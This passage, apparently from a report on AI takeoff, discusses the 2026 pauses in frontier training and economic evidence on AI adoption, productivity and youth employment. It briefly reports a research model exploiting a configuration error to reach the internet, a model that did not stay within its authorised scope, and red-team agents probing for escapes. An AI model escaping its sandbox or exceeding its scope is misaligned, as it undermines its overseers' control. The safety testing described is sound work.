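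The loss would stay reversible for years, which is the most important limit on the argument. As long as people control courts, elections and armies, they can tax AI companies heavily or forbid them to replace certain workers. Kulveit and colleagues say the share of American output paid to labour has been stable for over a century. A large and lasting fall in that share, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from people's wages, would be a warning while there was still time to respond.

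### The pauses of 2026

The most direct evidence that people can still stop AI development is that companies briefly halted some of it in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted runs in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

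OpenAI's August pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. That month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

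OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they used tools. During the pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

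OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. Theft would be as irreversible as publication, so it makes sense to improve security before training a model worth stealing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers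 have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

Six weeks is a lot to give up in a close race. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, Anthropic could also lose as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve a year or so earlier, minus whatever the smaller experiments recover.

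Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. The company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. A document it filed for its share listing on 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the announcement was only partly new. The filing also makes the delay more credible, as the blog post concedes, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

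These pauses are strong evidence against the claim that AI development can no longer be halted. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models, and the models could not prevent this. The company then resumed work with its business intact. If a technical obstacle made a permanent pause impossible, an 11-day pause would have been impossible too.

But a short pause by one firm is weak evidence of whether the whole industry could stop for long. Few customers will change suppliers within two weeks, while a company that paused for two years would probably lose most of its customers. Staff and investors accepted the 2026 pauses knowing that work would resume. The companies also kept selling. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its own delay, as Tech Trenches notes.

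None of the pauses reversed AI development, either. The companies kept their existing models and used the time to make further training safer. Such a pause helps if the danger comes from weak safeguards that a few weeks of work can repair. It would do much less about the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a perfectly secure AI can still replace workers.

A regular delay could do more than an occasional pause. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading company. Such a wait would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. However good its AI became, a company could complete at most four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. Anthropic's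 14-day wait allows 26, far more than any company could complete while training runs take months. Much would depend on enforcement, since safety research is exempt and the same experiment can often serve both safety and capability.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people restricted or mostly chose not to pursue, including some genetic research and human cloning. These cases are useful precedents only where their conditions resemble those of AI.

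The closest match to the pauses of 2026 is the pause in recombinant DNA research, which involved joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments in case they created dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The United States issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

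Asilomar shows that scientists can pause research worldwide for a few months and restart under better rules. But the field was small and relied heavily on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the rules. Its first major products were also still years away, so few people lost money. AI companies pay for their own research and already compete for customers. The biologists also never tried to stop for good, and an industry soon grew out of their work.

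Creating gene-edited children is a better precedent for lasting restraint. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Many scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No country has made the practice routine. Grace finds this restraint notable because countries have largely held back without explicit coordination, even though the technology might make them more competitive.

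AI development would be much harder to stop politically than embryo editing. Many people find embryo editing repugnant, and a country that adopted it would wait some 20 years for the children to grow up. AI already has hundreds of millions of users, earns money now and has obvious military uses. But AI is physically easier to restrict, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, while a clinic can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory. Almost all of those chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict large training runs, though this would work best while leading models still need that many chips.

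## How far the change has reached firms and the economy

Most people will feel AI's effects mainly through the firms they work for and buy from. If a takeoff had reached those firms, it should eventually show up in statistics on output, productivity and investment. Economists worked out what to look for several years before ChatGPT was released.

### Nordhaus's economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, set the threshold for an economic singularity at growth of more than 20% a year. He asked what would have to be true for ever-cheaper computing to push growth that high.

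Cheap computing isn't enough, because people also need food, houses and energy. Its effect on the economy depends on how easily information can replace other things, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which people's use of computing rises, relative to everything else, when its relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. If it is below 1, they spend a shrinking share, even though they use more computing.

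If computing gets 10% cheaper every year and the elasticity is 1.25, spending on it grows about 2.5% a year relative to other spending. The fastest-improving part of the economy then gradually accounts for most spending, which raises total growth. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative spending on computing shrinks by about 5% a year, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference to the economy.

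Nordhaus simulated the first case for production, with a fixed workforce and machines that become 10% more productive each year. Growth goes off his chart after about 70 years. Owners of capital end up with nearly all the income, but wages rise faster and faster because workers get a small share of a very large total. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, points out that the rate of innovation in this simulation never changes. Steady technical progress can therefore produce explosive growth without a self-improvement loop.

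Nordhaus then listed seven things that should happen as an economy approaches such a singularity and checked them against American data.

| Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | A slightly shrinking share since 1929 | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | About 1.3% a year since 1949, drifting down slightly | Negative |
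| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It shrank slightly relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% of it in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
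| Wage growth speeds up | It fell from 2% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Even the two positive results pointed to a distant date. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the share kept rising as it had since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

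These tests are better at detecting a singularity that has begun than at ruling out a future one. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data. The extrapolations also assume that the elasticity stays constant, though AI could change it. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster but does not replace them. If an AI system could do the accountant's whole job, firms could replace labour with computing much more easily than they could between 2000 and 2013, so trends from those years would be a poor guide.

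### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, now maintains a set of indicators of this kind. Its *Transformation Tracker* follows 12, three of which come from a later version of Nordhaus's list. The lab left out his ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio might rise while firms build a lot of machinery before automation raises output much, then fall as they get far more output from each machine. This makes Nordhaus's negative result on that test less informative.

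For each indicator, the lab goes through three steps:

1. It fits a straight-line trend, with the usual ups and downs around it, to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019.
2. It simulates many possible paths after 2019 in which the indicator fluctuates around the level the trend had reached in 2010.
3. It compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated values. The evidence for a transformation is "strong" if the average is at or above the 95th percentile, "mild" from the 80th to the 95th, and "neutral" between the 20th and the 80th. At or below the 20th percentile, it counts as contradictory.

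In its update of 1 July 2026, the lab rated two indicators strong, four mild and six neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". The neutral ones include the three that a takeoff would eventually have to raise: growth in output, output per hour of work, and total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for.

If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would make about 0.6 of the 12 indicators strong and 1.8 mild on average. The actual count is higher, and none is contradictory. But three of the indicators measure software or computing equipment, so a boom in software spending could raise several at once.

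The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' fixed assets. Both had been rising for years, and the lab's method gives a high rating to an old trend that simply continues. Suppose an indicator stood at 20% in 2010 and rose by 0.2 points a year. By 2026 it would have reached 23.2% without speeding up, but the lab would compare it with simulated values centred on 20%. The lab chose this design because it counts a trend's persistence as evidence. That is defensible, since a gradual transformation could look just like a long trend.

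But it doesn't help much in deciding whether AI is the cause. Nordhaus had already found rises in much the same two quantities in 2015, and he noted that some researchers attributed much of the increase in capital's share to housing or measurement errors. A faster rise since about 2023 would be better evidence of an AI effect.

Another indicator tests Altman's idea of robots that build more robots. It is the share of spending on electronics that goes to the owners of machines and software rather than to workers, both at the factory and at all its suppliers. If machines could make more machines without human labour, this share would reach 100%. In July it was flat or falling slightly.

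### Why interest rates should rise

Most of the lab's indicators can move only after AI has changed the economy. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) could move earlier because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, lenders can charge higher rates. Firms would also compete to borrow if they expected very high returns from new machines.

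A standard formula in economics makes the connection explicit:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

Here θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the ten-year rate on inflation-protected US government bonds as an indicator. An earlier version of its *Takeoff Tracker* rated this indicator neutral. By July the rating had changed to mild, the only one that differed, though the bond rate was still not clearly outside its historical range.

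That is weak evidence, because ordinary causes such as heavy government borrowing can raise rates too. Suppose investors were certain that growth would be 2% for eight years and then 20% for two. Average growth over the decade would be 5.6%, and on the same assumptions the ten-year rate would rise by 3.6 percentage points, which would be easy to notice. If they gave this scenario only a 10% chance, the rise would be about a third of a point, too small to distinguish from normal movements. Fear of catastrophe would also raise rates, since people who don't expect to live long won't save much. So even from a large rise, we couldn't tell whether investors expected a gentle transition.

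### Many users, few reported profits

About 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau in November 2025 that they used AI, and about 22% did in July 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, discuss these figures. The bureau asked the same question throughout, so a change in wording can't explain the rise. If the share keeps rising at that pace, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031. The share of output that comes from firms using AI is probably higher, because these figures count a corner shop the same as a supermarket chain.

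Surveys of larger companies give much higher numbers. ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that in a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, almost nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. A large company meets that standard if its marketing department regularly uses a chatbot. Among organisations that used AI, 44% had begun to expand its use across the whole organisation, up from 38% a year earlier.

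Use of agents is less advanced. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of the 1,719 respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any effect on their organisation's profit before interest and tax. That share was 39% in the previous year's report, by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). A two-point difference could easily be chance even in a random sample of this size, so the share has been roughly flat.

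AI could be making firms more productive even if their profits are flat. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by 5% and competition forces them all to cut prices by the same amount, customers get the whole benefit and nobody's profit rises. But in that case official statistics should show higher productivity, and the Stanford lab's two productivity indicators showed no break from recent levels in July. Profits may instead be flat because people overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, or because they spend the time they save on work that matters little.

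Even among programmers, who took up AI early, use varies widely. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 170,000 programmers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions that American programmers produced in the programming language Python. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of proposed code changes at 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. That figure is a minimum, because programmers can submit AI-written code without leaving a trace.

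### From faster coding to finished software

Software is the best place to follow AI's effects from the tool to the final product, because programmers record every step. They save each small set of changes as a commit, then bundle commits into a pull request, asking colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the product. When enough has changed, the team publishes a release.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit staff spending on AI tools, so the paper treats the company's results as an upper bound for the industry.

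The company reached its target in ten months. Active developers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month each in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI wrote about 90% of them. Some of that rise would have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their preferred estimate is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

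The extra work seems substantive. Pull requests got larger, and the number that added features grew at least as fast as the total. Developers' output rose about 12% when they first used AI, but most of the total increase came over the following months. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance.

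Code review became less careful as output grew. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but slower damage, such as code that nobody understands, could take years to appear. Spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month.

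More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software for customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

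Developers are often unusually busy when they adopt any new tool, so Demirer and colleagues also examined two tools without AI. Activity rose after developers adopted either one, but the increase soon shrank to nothing for one tool and to 23% more commits for the other. Commits by users of the AI agents that work alongside a programmer stayed about 109% higher, so a temporary rise in activity around adoption can't explain most of the effect.

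Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of stages, each of which needs both the previous stage's output and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for someone to test it and decide what to publish. By their fitted values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did the later stages at their old pace. The actual rise of 30% suggests that newer agents already help with some of those stages.

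Customers are the last stage. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, didn't rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't increase either.

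Many of the extra apps may be bad, or users may not have time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and they had barely a year of data on the newest tools. They also couldn't observe software that companies build for internal use, where discovery matters much less because an employer can tell staff to use it. AI could be more valuable there than in the app stores.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

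Useful technology has failed to show up in economic statistics before. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Three years later, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, with belts running down to each machine. Owners built these factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the shaft. Many of the first to electrify just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory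 as it was.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them across a cheap single-storey building, and stop one without stopping the others. But few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still worked, so industries building new plants tended to switch first. Productivity growth in American manufacturing finally jumped in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

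Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later called this pattern a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, like a J on a graph. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and it takes five of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Output drops to 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm is also building up know-how that the statistics don't include in output. Once the redesign is finished, the same 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity rises 21% in a year, which overstates the gain just as the earlier figure understated it.

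The theory is plausible but hard to test early on. A firm that spends money on a useless technology also sees its productivity dip. Disappointing figures therefore fit both a J-curve and a technology that will never pay off, and only a later climb in productivity can distinguish the two. A climb doesn't always last, either. American productivity growth rose after Solow's remark but slowed again after the mid-2000s, as Nordhaus's data show.

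### The dispute over whether the upturn has come

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had begun to climb. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he estimated productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson concluded that the country was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase".

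Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, took the opposite view that week. Echoing Solow, he wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of AI's effects in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He was unsure whether AI has a J-curve.

The revised jobs figure gives Brynjolfsson only limited support. The United States has roughly 159 million jobs on company and government payrolls, so removing 403,000 from the count raises output per worker by about a quarter of one per cent. Most of the extra growth must have come from elsewhere. For example, firms that hired too many people during the pandemic may have cut staff without losing output. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics thought this explanation fitted the earlier job cuts in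 the technology and communications industries but not the later ones, which continued while those industries boomed. He credited AI with a large contribution.

AI would also have had to raise productivity a lot in a minority of firms to explain the whole rise. Suppose the 18% of firms that used it in late 2025 were larger than average and produced 40% of output. Their productivity would have had to grow by about three extra percentage points that year to add 1.3 points to the national figure. That is possible but hard to reconcile with the small share of organisations that report any effect on profit. Brynjolfsson himself said that many businesses were still using AI in minimal ways, though he had found a small group of "power users" who finished in hours work that used to take weeks.

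By July 2026, Brynjolfsson's own lab still rated productivity growth as neutral. This doesn't contradict his estimate, because the lab's baseline includes several years around 2000 when productivity also grew quickly, so one good year is not unusual by that standard. Brynjolfsson had said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, and on the evidence so far Slok's caution is the safer position.

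### How slow adoption can end in a rush

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, which would give people time to adjust. The first firms to adopt AI would discover its faults while few others depended on it, and later adopters could learn from their experience. If AI took over 30% of the work in an economy at an even pace over 20 years, its share of the work would rise by 1.5 percentage points a year.

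But adoption may be uneven. If firms handed over only 5 points in the first 15 years and the other 25 in the last five, the change would then average 5 points a year, after a long period of slow change in which people might reasonably have decided they had nothing to prepare for.

Amdahl's law makes this uneven pattern more likely. While people still do the later stages of making software, firms see small gains and have little reason to reorganise. If AI became good enough at testing and review as well, much of the benefit could arrive quickly.

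AI also keeps improving while firms wait. A factory owner who electrified in 1920 got a better motor than he would have in 1900, but it still only turned machinery. A firm that first adopts AI in 2031 may get a system that can do whole categories of work that the 2026 version couldn't, and would have to adjust to several years of progress at once. Its competitors might leave it little choice about when to adopt. Firms can rent AI over the internet, so they may not have to wait for buildings to wear out, as factory owners did.

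Several things could still spread the change over time. Banks, builders and hospitals face different obstacles, so they are unlikely to reorganise in the same year. Even after decades of delay, the surge from electrification took most of the 1920s. The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months to double its coding output, even with enthusiastic managers and unlimited access to the tools, neither of which most firms have.

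Young firms may be the first to show which pattern is coming, since they have no old systems or habits to replace. The larger gains in that company's newer code fit David's account, in which new plants electrified first. If start-ups built around AI begin to take customers from established firms in many industries, there is probably a growing amount of change still to come that the slow national figures don't yet show. If they don't, firms may be adopting AI slowly because, outside software, it isn't yet worth much more to them.

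## How quickly workers and households adjust

Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything holds up well for whole societies over several generations. Most Americans once worked on farms, and their descendants found other jobs. But a working life lasts about 40 years, so an adjustment that takes 60 years comes too late for many of the workers who need it. Economists have studied a few past upheavals closely enough to tell how both the country and the affected workers fared.

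### Three earlier upheavals

British wages fell far behind output in the late 18th and early 19th centuries. According to the estimates in Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Allen, an economic historian, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the 60 years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 would have turned 65 in 1840, just as wages began to catch up.

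Allen explains the pause with an economic model in which new machinery raised the demand for capital, so profits took a larger share of income. Owners reinvested those profits, but wages began to keep pace with output only after several decades. Other historians dispute parts of this account. Gregory Clark's wage index rises faster in the early nineteenth century, and war and rapid population growth also held living standards down. The British case is therefore good evidence that workers can wait a lifetime for their share of rising output, though only weak evidence that machines were the main cause of low wages.

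Telephone operators are a smaller case, and one where the effects of automation are easier to isolate. In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next 20 years, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network. Cities automated at different times, so James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could measure the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). When a city automated, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Yet young women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to have a job as those who came before them, because clerical and service work grew.

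Feigenbaum and Gross also linked census records to follow women who were already telephone operators when their city switched to dial service. Ten years later, these women were less likely to be working than operators in other cities, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The shock was fairly mild, because only a few per cent of young women's jobs were at switchboards, and offices were hiring typists.

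The growth of Chinese exports after 1990 hit American workers harder. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with the rest. Changes in American demand could also have affected imports, so they based their estimates on China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries.

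*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that the growth in Chinese competition had levelled off by 2010, but that the competition was still reducing employment rates and incomes in the exposed places in 2019. After allowing for gains elsewhere, 86% of the lost factory jobs resulted in lower overall employment, because other local industries didn't hire the workers. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39.

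*Places versus People* (2025), which the three wrote with two colleagues, uses records of individual workers. After 2010 the number of jobs in the exposed places more than recovered. But most of the new jobs, often in low-paid services, went to immigrants and people who had been too young to work when the shock arrived. The former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. The number of jobs in these towns was therefore a poor measure of how well those workers had adjusted.

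### Changing course in mid-career

New workers adapted to both the automation of telephone switching and Chinese competition by choosing different work. A girl of 16 who saw machines replacing operators could learn to type instead and lose very little. An operator of 40 had to give up skills and seniority she had spent 20 years building and start again.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, review earlier research on people who lost their jobs. These workers' earnings can stay lower for more than ten years, and some studies find unstable incomes for 15 to 20 years. Americans who lost their jobs between the ages of 55 and 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than those aged 35 to 44. People who moved to more skilled work caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to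 less skilled work never did.

Households make up for part of their lost income by spending less. In Denmark, which has generous benefits, they cut spending by about 30% of the income they lost. Savings give people time to look for a suitable job instead of taking the first one they are offered, although researchers have found little evidence that the longer search leads to higher pay.

Most of these studies cover people who lost their jobs while employers elsewhere were still hiring. If AI eliminated jobs in many occupations at once, the losses could be larger.

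### The same job losses over 20 years and over three

Retirement can absorb a large decline in jobs if the decline is slow. Imagine an occupation of a million people whose ages are spread evenly over a 40-year career. Each year 25,000 of them retire, and employers normally hire 25,000 beginners to replace them. AI then eliminates 400,000 of the jobs at a steady pace. Assume that:

- nobody leaves the occupation before retirement unless they lose their job;
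- employers stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone;
- beginners who can't get in find work in other occupations.

| | Over 20 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs eliminated per year | 20,000 | About 133,000 |
| Retirements during the decline | 500,000 | 75,000 |
| Beginners hired | 100,000 | None |
| Beginners who need a different career | 400,000 | 75,000 |
| Workers who lose their jobs | None | 325,000 |

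In both cases, 400,000 people have to do something else. If the change takes 20 years, they are all beginners, who can change their plans fairly easily. If it takes three years, most of them are established workers, who face the long-lasting losses that Manning and Aguirre describe.

On these assumptions, employers have to dismiss workers if the decline takes less than 16 years (400,000 ÷ 25,000). Many people also change occupation by choice. If another 50,000 did so each year, the occupation could shrink by 400,000 in a little over five years without any dismissals, and 175,000 workers would lose their jobs in the three-year decline instead of 325,000. But people are less likely to leave when few other jobs are available. In the places exposed to Chinese competition, fewer people moved in or out than otherwise would have.

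The most doubtful assumption is that beginners can find other work. It held for the young women who would otherwise have become telephone operators, because AT&T's switches didn't replace typists or waitresses. If AI took over much of the work in many occupations at once, even a slow decline in jobs could leave beginners with few good alternatives. And if firms rushed to adopt AI after years of little change, the slow years would not help much, because employers would have kept hiring people into jobs that were about to disappear.

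### Fewer jobs for beginners

In the slow case, the decline affects beginners long before any established worker loses a job. Something like this has happened in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

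Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had also risen by 10%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

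The gap has been widening, though more slowly than some reports suggest. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) compares the 19% with 13% a year earlier, but the 13% came from a different calculation, which adjusted for events that affected whole firms. Calculated the same way as the 19%, the gap in July 2025 was 15%.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Starting pay for young workers in exposed jobs hardly changed relative to pay in other jobs. Freelancers, who have no employer to protect them, were affected sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writers on one online platform were earning 5.2%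 less per month four months after ChatGPT's release.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for young people. Working through tasks with the model had no such association for them, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

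Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, partly because the results depend on how they account for education. The difference in growth between the most and least exposed groups falls from about 18 percentage points to 9 when they compare occupations that employ similar shares of graduates. The smaller number is the better guide if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduate jobs in general, but if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and the larger number is better.

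In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024, but the gap was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, and disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey found faster growth in exposed jobs. The payroll sample contains mostly larger firms that survived the whole period, so some of the young people they didn't hire may have found similar work elsewhere.

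### Remote work, the pandemic boom or AI

Early in 2026, about 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of all workers (ABC News, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, 2026). Several economists doubt that AI is the main reason, partly because of the timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly data to estimate how likely people in each occupation were to be claiming unemployment insurance. In the occupations most exposed to AI, this likelihood started to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and levelled off after the release.

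Many new graduates can't claim this insurance, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to take jobs exposed to AI, and this decline also began before ChatGPT was released.

ChatGPT can't have caused the part of the decline in young workers' employment that came before its release, but it could have contributed to the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can separate the two periods because some of their data go back to 2018. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, as the pandemic closed shops and restaurants while office staff worked from home. It then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.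 The other 17 came later, and a return to pre-pandemic levels can't explain them.

Remote work might explain the fall in junior hiring. Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, and managers find it harder to teach or supervise them when they work from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, note that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict the fall when analysed separately. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

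They also found that employers that had actually offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar employers that hadn't. By 2025, hiring in financial analysis had shifted from junior to senior workers by about one in every 20 new hires, relative to carpentry, which people can't do from home.

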